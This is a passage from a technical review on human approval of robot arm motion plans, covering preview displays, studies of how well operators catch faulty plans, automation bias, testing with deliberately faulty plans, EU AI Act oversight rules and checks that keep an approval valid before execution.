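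A line along the gripper's path shows the whole motion at a glance, provided the line matches the path the gripper will take. *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tablet app that draws a virtual robot arm over the camera's picture of a real table. People guide the arm with their hands to record demonstrations for training a real robot. An early version showed the gripper's path as straight lines. In a test with ten people, three said the lines helped them understand where the arm was going, and three others asked for a more accurate path. The researchers replaced the lines with the exact curve.

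The difference can be large enough to cause a collision. If a single joint swings a hand 0.7 metres from its axis through 50 degrees, the hand ends up 59 centimetres from where it started. Halfway through, it is 6.6 centimetres to one side of the straight line between those points, so it could hit a bottle that stands well clear of that line.

Five of the ten users complained that the app did not detect collisions, so they couldn't tell whether a recorded motion was feasible. Wang and colleagues added a replay with a partly transparent arm, which users could inspect from other angles by moving the tablet. They did not add automatic collision detection because building a depth map would have been too demanding for the tablet. An operator's workstation has more computing power and should provide both the replay and automatic collision warnings.

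Four people said the full-size virtual arm blocked their view of the scene. The early version could replace the arm with a cylinder at the gripper's position, which uncovers the table but hides the elbow. That is reasonable when the user is choosing a grip, but not when they are approving a path and need to see the elbow. EVE's users were recording motions for a virtual robot and risked nothing if they overlooked a fault, so their comments are better evidence of what people want to see than of what makes approval safe.

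### Answering the prompt

In Director, a prompt is a short message such as "Please approve the footstep plan", with buttons to accept or reject. The operator can correct the drill model while the prompt about it is still open, without pausing the task. Rejecting a plan pauses the queue, and the operator then decides what to do next.

A single reject button covers several decisions that need different responses from the software:

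| Decision | When it fits | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The goal and the route are both sound | Send exactly the trajectory in the preview |
| Reject | The motion should not happen, or the operator needs time to think | Cancel the plan and keep the robot still |
| Edit the goal | The hand is heading for the wrong place or grip | Cancel the plan, then plan for the new goal |
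| Replan | The goal is right but the route is not | Keep the goal and add the operator's objection as a constraint |
| Take manual control | No acceptable plan is available | Cancel all waiting motions and show clearly who has control |

The operator's objection matters because without it the planner may repeat the fault. Suppose the scene model does not record that a pipe is hot, and 70% of the routes a sampling planner finds pass too close to it. If the operator rejects a plan without giving a reason, the next one has the same 70% chance of being bad. The operator will look at 3.3 plans on average to find a good one, and about one time in four the first four plans will all be bad. An optimiser that starts from the same initial guess may return the rejected route.

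If the operator can click on the pipe and ask for ten centimetres of clearance, the software can add a constraint for every posture $q_k$ in the motion:

$$D_{\text{pipe}}(q_k) \ge 0.10\ \text{m}.$$

Here $D_{\text{pipe}}$ is the distance from the robot to that pipe. The next plan then has to keep the required distance. If no such plan exists, the software should report which constraint blocked it.

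A short menu of reasons would cover most rejections. "Too close", "awkward posture" and "wrong grip" change the planning problem. "Wrong object" and "the scene has changed" should take the operator back to the fitting step or to a new scan, because another route through the same scene model would not help. Some changes, such as keeping the arm away from a hot pipe, should also apply to later plans. When the MIT robot's right arm was damaged on the first day of the finals, the operators could switch all one-handed plans to the left arm with a single setting. The screen should list the constraints in force so that a forgotten one doesn't keep blocking good routes.

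A prompt's wording can make the check easier or harder. "Please approve the footstep plan" identifies the plan but also suggests the answer. A more useful prompt would be "Move left arm to canister 14? Smallest gap 32 mm, at the pipe; 26 mm needed. Scan 40 s old." Buttons marked "Move arm" and "Don't move" are clearer than "OK" and "Cancel", which could refer to the motion or to the message.

Faster planners have made accidental approval more likely. Director showed the prompts for the object and then the motion in the same panel, with the same pair of buttons. If planning takes 42 milliseconds, as in the cuRoboV2 tests, the motion prompt can appear between the two clicks of a double-click, and the operator would then approve a motion without having seen it. To prevent this, the software can keep the accept button inactive until the preview ends, put the button somewhere else for motions,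 or require the operator to hold it down for a second. An extra "Are you sure?" message is weaker protection because people soon learn to click through it. Rejecting should always take a single click, since after an accidental rejection the operator loses only the time needed to plan and watch the motion again.

### Screens, tablets and headsets

Flat screens make depth errors easy to miss. In the main EVE study, 14 people recorded motions for everyday tasks, including pressing a light switch with millimetre precision. In one alternative to EVE, people steered a real arm with a virtual reality controller while viewing the scene as a point cloud on an ordinary monitor, and most failed to press the switch. Wang and colleagues blame unintuitive controls and the difficulty of seeing where the switch was. With an older tablet app, people often touched a point near the switch instead of the switch.

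Everyone who tried the switch task with EVE succeeded. EVE drew a line on the table below the gripper, like a shadow, which helped users judge the gripper's position. The virtual arm also followed the user's hand, so the success can't be attributed to the shadow alone. People had only 30 seconds to practise with each method, and there were only ten trials per task. The study still gives some reason to add a shadow and a movable viewpoint to a desktop preview, and both are easy to add.

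An augmented reality headset draws the planned motion in the real room, where the wearer can see depth directly. Rosen and colleagues compared such a headset with a flat display and with no display (cited by Wang and colleagues). *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants judged whether a robot arm's path would collide with blocks on a table. With the headset, they took 62% less time and were 16% more accurate. This comparison is the most relevant to plan approval because the participants were checking a planned path for collisions.

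Newbury and colleagues tested whether a headset could reveal a robot's mistake about an object's position. Sixteen people handed a cube to a robot arm. The headset showed a wireframe where the software estimated the cube to be and a translucent gripper in the planned grasp. In half the conditions, the researchers shifted that estimate by about ten centimetres and rotated it by about ten degrees around each axis. The person then had to move the cube to where the gripper would close.

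| Condition | Failed handovers without the display | Failed handovers with the display |
|---|---|---|
| No added error | 4 | 4 |
| Added error | 10 | 4 |

Each of the four conditions also included 48 successful handovers, so with the added error, the failure rate was about 17% without the display and 8% with it. A lower rate with the display makes sense, because a wireframe floating beside the real cube is an obvious sign of a bad fit. But if we treat the attempts as independent, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Participants also rated their trust in the robot higher with the display (3.94 out of 5, against 3.06 without it), which is an advantage only if the robot is reliable enough to justify that trust.

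These headset results are hard to apply to a contaminated room because the wearer has to see the real robot and its surroundings. A remote operator can instead see the plan drawn over a camera image, but that image is flat, which brings back the depth problem.

A virtual reality headset can show a remote operator the scene model in depth, which should make narrow gaps and misplaced objects easier to notice. However, when Wozniak and colleagues compared a headset with a screen, they tested how people added a missing object and did not test whether they could spot a bad plan. A hose missing from the scene model will also not appear in the headset. For most desks, a large screen with two linked views, a camera picture and calculated clearances seems the sensible starting point, with a headset as an option for cluttered scenes.

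### Simulation before execution at the 2015 finals

The largest comparison of teams that did and did not simulate motions beforehand comes from the DARPA finals, where researchers studied 20 of the 23 teams. They watched the robots and the control rooms, divided the tasks into subtasks, and compared attempts, times and incidents with the way each team operated its robot.

According to Boston Engineering's summary, simulation before execution was the only interface technique that showed a statistically significant difference between users and non-users. Among highly trained teams, those that simulated were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The researchers also scored each team's "technique", which covered adapting to low bandwidth, robot stability and task strategy. Among high-scoring teams, those that simulated were more successful but also had more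 incidents.

The summary gives no group sizes or p-values for these results, so we can't tell whether the 2.5 represents ten teams or three. In the abstract of their journal article on the study, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) emphasise a combination of features, including a good balance between the capabilities of operator and robot, and several displays that combine sensor data and let the operator change the frame of reference.

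The lack of a significant difference for combined sensor displays means little, because 19 of the 20 teams had one. With a single team on the other side, even a large benefit could have gone undetected. Testing several techniques also makes a chance finding more likely. Boston Engineering mentions three as examples. If none of the three had any effect and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one significant result would be

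$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

With ten tests it would be about 40%.

A bigger problem is that teams chose their own methods. A team with the time and skill to build a good simulation probably also had a better robot, better software and more practice. The evaluation's data show how much the robot mattered. Seven teams had robots that could work in a stable position, for example on wheels or tracks, and these robots took four of the top five places. They completed every door subtask, while the other robots completed 80%. They fell in 2.4% of their attempts to move around, compared with 10.3% for the others. A team lost ten minutes if a fall required a reset, although one robot got up by itself and finished the door task. Two of the seven teams with stable robots still scored zero.

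A simple example shows how such a difference could produce the whole result. Suppose a stable robot completes six tasks and an unstable one completes two, and simulation has no effect on either. Four of the five teams that simulate have stable robots, and none of the five that don't simulate has one. The simulating teams complete an average of

$$\frac{4 \times 6 + 1 \times 2}{5} = 5.2$$

tasks, and the others complete two. The simulating teams look 2.6 times as successful even though their simulations achieved nothing. Comparing only highly trained teams removes some of the difference in preparation, but it doesn't make their robots equal.

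The higher number of incidents is just as hard to interpret. If the researchers counted total incidents, successful teams may have had more because they attempted more tasks. For example, a team with incidents in two of eight tasks has a higher total than a team that got stuck after two tasks and had an incident in one, even though its incident rate is lower. Operators may also have attempted riskier motions because the simulation looked fine. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the published totals aren't enough to distinguish between them.

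The finals also suited simulation unusually well because teams knew the dimensions of most objects in advance and had practised with matching virtual models. Boston Engineering warns that the technique can do less in an unfamiliar place.

Simulation probably helped some teams, because it let operators work out a motion while they waited for new pictures. To measure how much it helped, researchers would need to have the same operators use the same robot with the preview on for some runs and off for others, in random order. They could also include some bad plans and count how many the operators stopped.

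## Whether operators catch bad plans

Approving plans is a detection task. Most plans are sound, and the operator has to use what the screen shows to pick out the few bad ones. Measuring how well an operator does this requires two error rates, the share of bad plans approved and the share of sound plans rejected, because an operator can bring either one to zero by giving every plan the same answer.

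### What the check prevents

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad. The operator catches 80% of the bad plans and rejects 10% of the sound ones. The robot then carries out 10 bad plans and 855 sound ones, so about 1.2% of the executed plans are bad. Without the check, 5% would be bad.

Now suppose the planner improves until only 5 plans in 1,000 are bad. The operator rarely sees a fault and looks less carefully, so the share of bad plans caught falls to 50%.

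| Per 1,000 plans | Older planner, 80% detection | Better planner, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 50 | 5 |
| Bad plans the operator stops | 40 | 2.5 |
| Bad plans the robot executes | 10 | 2.5 |
| Sound plans the operator rejects | 95 | 99.5 |
| Bad share of executed plans | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| Bad share without any check | 5% | 0.5% |

The work is about four times safer than before because of the planner, not the operator's checks. The operator now checks 400 plans for each bad one stopped, up from 25. At 15 seconds a check, that takes 100 minutes instead of about six. By the break-even rule $p(1-m)L > c$, approval is now worthwhile only if a bad motion costs more than 400 times as much as a check, where 25 times used to be enough. Approval is therefore easily worthwhile when a bad motion could make a canister leak, but probably not when it could only dent a box.

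Psychologists combine the two error rates in a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The formula is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of bad plans the operator rejects, $F$ is the share of sound plans they reject, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first operator has a $d'$ of $0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12$. An operator who rejects plans at random has a $d'$ of zero, however many they reject.

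Detection can also fall without any carelessness. To keep the average loss low, an operator should reject a plan only if

$$\frac{P(\text{what they see}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{what they see}\mid\text{sound})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false rejection and $C_M$ the cost of a missed fault. When $p$ drops from 5% to 0.5%, $(1-p)/p$ rises from 19 to 199, so the operator should demand about ten times as much evidence. An operator who makes that adjustment and keeps a $d'$ of 2.12 would catch only 39% of the bad plans, but would also reject fewer than 1% of the sound ones.

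The operator in the table's last column still rejects 10% of sound plans, but their $d'$ has dropped to 1.28, which means they have become worse at telling faulty plans from sound ones. A supervisor who records only missed faults can't distinguish this from a more lenient standard, and the two need different responses. Reminding the operator of the harm a spill would do may correct a standard that is too lenient, but it won't help someone who can't see the fault.

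### Tests with planned robot motions

The experiment closest to plan approval is in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017). They asked 32 novices to judge whether each of 14 robot arm motions would collide with blocks on a table. Some blocks hid others, so nobody could see them all from one place.

Each person did the task in three ways. In the first, they had no preview and watched the real arm move, pressing a button if they expected a collision. In the second, they saw the arm's planned poses in a point cloud on a monitor and could move the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. In the third, they wore a headset that showed the same poses over the real table.

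| Measure | No preview | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Average $d'$ | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per judgement | not comparable | 19.39 s | 11.95 s |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or no preview. They were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no preview, even though everyone did the no-preview runs first and so had some practice before using the monitor. This is a concern for remote operators, who mostly work at a monitor and can't stand beside the robot in a headset.

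The averages show that the headset reduced time by 38%, not the 62% stated in the paper's abstract and repeated by Newbury and colleagues. The mistake may have arisen because the headset time was 62% of the monitor time.

If we take the monitor's average $d'$ of 0.94 at face value, an operator who rejected 10% of sound plans would catch only about 37% of the bad ones. In the example with 50 bad plans, the robot would execute 32. To catch 80% of the bad plans, the operator would have to reject 46% of the sound ones.

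A trained operator with a modern interface should do better than Rosen's participants, who were novices viewing a deliberately awkward scene on a monitor that showed no collision warnings or clearances. Showing many future poses at once may also have hurt their performance. In a six-person pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), a virtual reality tool for judging a robot's reach, a cloud of semi-transparent poses helped people see how much space the robot would take up but hid crucial parts of the scene. On the other hand, Rosen's participants knew they were looking for collisions, which an operator on a routine shift may half forget. Rosen's study is nine years old, and *ROS2MR* (2026) still cites it as evidence for mixed-reality previews.

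In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked thirty people to accept or reject written plans, each a list of steps for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. The plans from a conventional planner were all correct, while half of those from a language model were wrong. People judged 76% of the language model's plans correctly and 88% of the conventional planner's, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Since all the conventional planner's plans were correct, people wrongly rejected about 12% of them.

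In another condition, participants could send the language model's plan back for revision from a step they chose, and their accuracy was 69%. The drop from 76% could be chance, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan. An operator who rejects a route and asks for another could make the same assumption, so a replanned motion deserves as careful a check as the first.

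Participants judged only two plans in each condition and saw no motion, so the figures don't measure how many bad arm movements people would miss. Half the language model's plans were wrong, so participants also had more reason to be suspicious than an operator who sees one bad plan in 200.

### Novices, experts and confidence

An operator's training affects when they intervene and whether intervening helps. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some relevant knowledge, and five were experienced. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

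Novices intervened significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. The robot explored more after help from those two groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference to how much it explored.

In one tunnel, the robot did better without help. Its only serious mistake there came late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Most had been watching for the robot to stop or slow down, and it was still moving normally.

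Nineteen participants also rated their confidence out of 10. Novices averaged 7.0, the experienced group 6.8, and the intermediate group 4.2. Selecting operators by confidence would therefore not have separated the worst-performing group from the best-performing one.

The study included only five experienced people, so it is weak evidence about experts. Its statistical tests of timing also appear to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person did four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Participants interrupted a moving robot instead of judging a plan beforehand. An early, unhelpful intervention resembles a false rejection, but the study has no equivalent of approving a bad plan.

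### Why people accept bad plans

Most of the evidence on why operators miss faults comes from other kinds of work. The closest parallel to preview-and-approve control is management by consent in the cockpit, where automation proposes an action and the pilot has to agree. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a reasonable instruction incorrectly.

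Pilots often failed to detect conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Similarly, a robot operator might ask for a grasp and receive a plan that also rolls the robot's base forward, which the operator may not notice while watching the hand close on the canister.

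Automation bias leads an operator to give the machine's proposal more weight than the evidence justifies, while complacency, a closely related problem, leads the operator to stop gathering evidence because earlier proposals were right. At 40 plans a day and 5 bad plans per 1,000, a bad plan appears about once a working week. On most days there is no bad plan to find, so the operator learns to see checking as unnecessary.

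*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates of automation bias in an identification task with an AI adviser. When the advice was wrong on easy items, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for members of the public and 8.3% for cadets at the US Military Academy. This suggests that training may help, although cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. Similarly, an operator who needs half a minute to drag a misplaced object model into position has a reason to accept it as close enough.

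These experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks like their usual work, which included all four that didn't find it. A bomb technician with a robot beside a live device has a strong reason to check each plan carefully. But after months of correct plans, checking may feel pointless, and a short study can't reproduce that experience.

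The evidence on time pressure is less consistent than the pilots' results suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. It also notes that automation bias occurs even when people have only one job to do, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. More time won't help an operator much if the preview lacks the information they need.

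Operators can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is around the robot, what it means and what is about to happen. An operator who is consulted only occasionally has to rebuild that understanding for every question. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings by US accident investigators about a driverless taxi in Texas. The taxi had stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, although the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the taxi drove past it. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows that a human answer can add risk, since the taxi was behaving safely until a person overruled it, but one case doesn't show how often remote staff make such mistakes.

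Operators can miss a problem even when the interface shows it. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025), one experienced operator steered a robot arm by hand to tighten a bolt 20 times. The only failure came when the arm hit itself without the operator noticing, although the interface displayed the arm's full posture. The operator was presumably concentrating on the bolt.

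### When the preview repeats the planner's mistake

Some bad plans are impossible to catch in the preview, however alert the operator is, because the software draws the preview from the same scene model it used to compute the plan. If the model has a canister in the wrong place, the preview still shows a neat grasp. Because of this shared-error problem, the preview is not an independent check on the plan, though it can look like one.

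Even small errors of this kind can spoil a task. *CoEnv* (2026) describes a system that plans for several arms in a simulated copy of the workspace. Errors in camera calibration and in the estimated positions of objects shifted the real motions by millimetres, causing some failures in all five test tasks. A cube slid off the one below it because the arm had released it slightly off-centre. Two arms that were each 2 to 3 millimetres out couldn't hold a ball between them.

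In a test of their bolting robot, which waits for the operator's approval after each step, Pagliara and colleagues introduced a larger error by shifting the software's estimate of the bolt's position by 4.26 centimetres. They assumed that the operator would approve the resulting plan. The operator noticed the error only once the arm was moving, in the picture from a camera on the arm, then stopped the arm and finished the approach by hand. Because the researchers assumed the miss, the test does not measure how often operators would miss such an error, but it does show that a camera picture can expose a fault that the preview had hidden.

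Past a certain point, giving the operator different evidence helps more than asking for more care. Suppose 30 of the 50 bad plans in the earlier example have faults that are visible in the preview, such as an elbow swinging into a pipe, and the other 20 come from errors in the scene model. If the operator catches 90% of the visible faults and none of the others, the robot executes 23 bad plans. Perfect attention to the preview would only reduce that to 20. A separate camera view that let the operator catch half of the hidden faults as well would reduce it from 23 to 13.

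### Remedies and their costs

An independent camera view addresses the shared-error problem most directly. The operator needs to see the raw picture, because an object model drawn over it can distract from the real object. The view should come from the side if the most likely error is in depth. Besides the bolting test, the supporting evidence is Newbury and colleagues' handover experiment, which had fewer failures when a display showed the robot's estimate against the real cube, though the difference could have been chance. An independent view requires another camera to mount and protect, a few seconds of comparison per plan, and bandwidth. Over a link as slow as the one at the 2015 finals, a single picture could take longer to arrive than the plan took to compute.

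Automatic checks aren't affected by boredom, so they should screen out every plan with a fault that software can find before the operator sees it. But a collision check that uses the same scene model as the preview can't detect faults that the preview doesn't show. Suppose 50 plans are bad, 30 with visible faults and 20 with hidden ones. If the check removes 27 of the 30, the operator is left with 23 bad plans, 20 of which look fine in the preview. The operator's time is then better spent comparing the scene model with the camera picture than looking for collisions a second time.

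Some newer checks use other information. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor for learned policies that takes the camera image and the next actions the policy proposes, and predicts the risk of carrying them out. Because it works from the image, it might notice some errors that a scene model would hide. Its developers trained it only on whether whole runs had succeeded. Every moment of a successful run counted as zero risk, while in a failed run the target rose steadily:

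$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the number of steps. This saves people from having to mark where each run went wrong. But a fatal mistake a quarter of the way through gets a risk of only about 0.25, so the warning may come late. *VerifyLLM* (2025) applies a language model and formal logic to an earlier stage, the list of steps, and looks for errors in it before the robot starts. That kind of check could catch a missing or misplaced step, but not a canister in the wrong place.

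False alarms are the main drawback of automatic checks. If 5 of 1,000 plans are bad, a checker that flags 80% of bad plans and 2% of sound ones would raise 4 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. An operator who finds that five in six alarms are false may start dismissing them.

When Chen and colleagues added explanations to a language model's plans, people judged 88% of the plans correctly instead of 76%, a significant improvement. But the researchers had written these explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. People still made the wrong choice 12% of the time. A planner would not have proposed a plan it had identified as wrong, so its own explanation won't point out the error. If the software explains a grasp from a faulty scene model, it will still describe the fingers closing around the canister. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025),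 which deals with software assistants, warns that people may overlook steps that are wrong but convincing. Measurements are safer to show operators than explanations, for instance how far the fitted model lies from the scanned points, or how old the scan is.

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. If both watch the same preview in the example above, neither can see the hidden faults, so the number of bad plans executed falls only from 23 to about 20. If either reviewer can reject a plan and each rejects 10% of sound ones, together they reject 19%, or about 180 in the example. Checking also takes nearly twice as much staff time, and each reviewer may look less carefully because the other is there. The robot studies by Rosen, Chen and their colleagues tested people working alone, so they offer no evidence on how pairs perform.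 A second reviewer would add more by checking the object against the camera picture, without seeing the preview, while the first judges the motion.

In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people who remotely supervised simulated vehicles rated choosing among proposed paths higher than the other ways of giving instructions. But at least one path was always good, so the study didn't test whether they would notice if every option was bad. That could happen if all the routes came from the same faulty scene model, because they would share its error.

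The last remedy is to ask for approval less often and save the operator's attention for the steps that need it. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to decide when an exploring robot should call its operator. The software learned from 134 simulated runs to call when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and the operator was likely to be able to help. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the labels on objects the robot had found.

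| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rules alerted the operator whenever the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned alerts did better on every measure in the table, which is good evidence that fewer, better-timed requests can help both the operator and the task. But the researchers measured success by explored area and did not count dangerous situations in which the software sent no alert. Software that learns not to alert operators when it predicts their help would be useless would also be poorly suited to work near a bomb, where an operator who can't suggest a better motion should still be able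 to refuse the planned one.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 arm-motion plans are bad. An operator who checks them all and catches 80% of the bad ones lets the robot execute 10. Now suppose software marks 200 plans as risky, including 45 of the bad ones, and the operator checks only those. This saves 80% of the work, but at the same detection rate the operator stops 36 bad plans and the robot executes 14. To keep the number at 10, the operator would have to catch 89% of the bad plans they see. That is plausible, since nearly a quarter of the plans they check are now bad. The main weakness is that the software can sort plans wrongly. If it estimates risk from the scene model, it rates a plan that passes close to an undetected hose as low-risk, and nobody checks it. Around hazardous material, it is safer to choose which plans need approval by the type of step and the possible loss, so that an operator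 must approve every contact, lift and cut regardless of the software's rating.

### Testing with deliberately faulty plans

An organisation can measure how many bad plans its operators catch by mixing faulty plans into the ordinary approval prompts. The software must block these plans from reaching the robot, whatever the operator answers, and then tell the operator that the prompt was a test. Operators should know that tests occur, but not when to expect them.

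A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in 60 independent trials is $(1-m)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

An operator with a perfect score in 60 trials could still be missing one bad plan in 20. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss.

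The mix of faults matters as much as the number. Sixty trials spread over six types of fault leave ten for each, and catching all ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26% for that type. The test needs to include misplaced models, missing obstacles, the wrong one of two similar objects, and gaps that are too narrow. To reproduce an error shared by the plan and the preview, the tester shifts the canister in the scene model, so the software generates both from the wrong position while the camera shows the real one. Simply drawing a visibly wrong motion would make the fault much easier to catch.

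The frequency of tests also affects the result. If half the prompts are faulty, as with the language model's plans in Chen's experiment, operators become suspicious and catch more faults than they would at work. If one prompt in 20 is a test, running 60 tests takes 1,200 prompts, or 30 working days at 40 prompts a day. This is slower but more realistic, and the tests may keep operators alert by giving them something to find. The organisation should also record false rejections during this period, because an operator who knows about the tests can score perfectly by rejecting anything doubtful.

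These trials count the faults operators missed but don't show whether the software's proposal led operators to miss them. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of this effect from medical research, the share of cases in which a person who was right at first switches to the machine's wrong answer. For a robot, the operator could mark where the gripper should close before seeing the plan. If the operator marks the right spot but then approves a plan to close the gripper somewhere else, the proposal has changed a correct judgement.

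### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" that they might rely on the output automatically or too much, to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system.

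*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises Article 14's provision on awareness of automation bias as a vague recognition of human fallibility, and finds it surprising that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness alone is also the wrong goal for a robot operator. A warning in the training manual might satisfy the wording, but an operator who knows all about automation bias still can't see a canister's true position in a preview that shows it in the wrong place. Results from faulty-plan tests would be much better evidence of effective oversight, although Article 14 doesn't require them.

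The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Whether a robot's planner counts as high-risk depends on the product and its use.

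Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's bomb disposal robot would normally fall outside Article 14. A police force that uses the same model for ordinary law enforcement can't rely on the exclusion.

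## Carrying out an approved motion safely

An operator approves a motion for a specific situation, and that situation can change before the robot moves. The canister may roll, the robot's wheels may settle into soft ground, or the command may wait in a queue while the radio is down. The robot has to check that the approval still applies and stop by itself if the motion departs from the plan.

### What an approval covers

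An approval should cover one trajectory, one starting pose and one version of the scene model, and it should expire. To enforce this, the software can number every plan and every version of the scene model and attach both numbers to the approval. Just before moving, the robot checks that both numbers match and that

$$|q_i - q_{i,\text{start}}| \le \delta \ \text{ for every joint } i, \qquad t - t_{\text{scan}} \le T.$$

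Here $q_i$ is a joint's measured angle, $q_{i,\text{start}}$ is its angle at the start of the plan, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. The present time is $t$, the scan used to make the plan was taken at $t_{\text{scan}}$, and $T$ is the time limit. The robot's clock can supply both $t$ and $t_{\text{scan}}$, so it doesn't have to be synchronized with the operator's.

If the arm is not at the starting pose, it first has to jump there, a motion nobody has previewed. Approving only a hand position leaves even more of the motion unspecified. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, describe a system in which one person steers two robot arms while an AI agent runs two more. They attribute 13 of 20 failures to low-level control, mostly in arms that received a hand position and computed the joint angles themselves. The same command could succeed in one trial and fail in the next because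 the arm started from a different posture.

Each approval should work only once. If the robot carries out a motion but its confirmation gets lost, the operator's computer might send the approval again, and the robot could repeat the reach with a canister already in its hand. The robot can prevent this by keeping a list of used plan numbers and ignoring duplicate approvals.

The time limit guards against changes that the sensors can't detect. If the path has 10 millimetres of clearance and the base could creep by 0.1 millimetres a second, that clearance lasts 100 seconds. An arm bolted to the floor can have a much longer limit. The limit also has to allow time for planning, the preview and transmission over the link, or every approval will expire before it arrives.

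### Checks before the robot moves

Several things can invalidate a plan even if the arm hasn't moved and the approval is only seconds old. Before starting, the robot should check:

- **The base.** If a wheeled robot turns by one degree as it settles, a hand 1.2 metres away shifts by 21 millimetres, more than the whole gap in the earlier pipe example.
- **The object.** A fresh measurement shows whether the canister is still where the operator confirmed it.
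- **The route.** A new scan can reveal a hose that has fallen across the arm's path.
- **The hand.** The gripper should be empty, or hold the load that the planner assumed.
- **The controllers.** No other program should still be commanding one of the joints.
- **The stops.** The force sensors, brakes and link monitor should all be working.

The approval should lapse if the base or the object has moved farther than the plan allows. The threshold can't be zero, because measurements vary. If repeated fits of a motionless canister differ by 3 millimetres, a 2-millimetre threshold will cancel many sound approvals. A 10-millimetre threshold will cancel few, but the designer has to allow for those 10 millimetres in the planned clearance.

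Lin and colleagues built a system that reuses stored plans and checks before each run whether the scene still fits the plan. It compares features such as the number of possible grasps it detects, and plans again if they don't match. When the researchers added or removed an object, the system detected the change and adjusted the plan. But a count of grasps is too coarse for approving a motion near a hazard, because the count can stay the same when a canister slides ten centimetres.

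If the canister has moved only slightly, the software could shift the grip to match and continue without asking the operator again. But the operator has not seen the new path, which may put the robot's elbow in a different place. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to approve a limited correction along with the plan, for example up to 10 millimetres at the grip, after the software has checked every path within that range for collisions. Any larger correction needs a new preview.

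### Monitoring the motion

While the arm moves, the robot compares the measured joint angles with the planned ones many times a second and stops if they differ too much. This limit can be based on the clearance budget, which allowed the arm to stray 10 millimetres from its path. If the hand is 0.7 metres from the shoulder, a shoulder error of 0.8 degrees moves the hand about that far. Errors in several joints can add up, so it is better to calculate the actual positions of the hand and elbow and limit how far they can stray from the planned ones.

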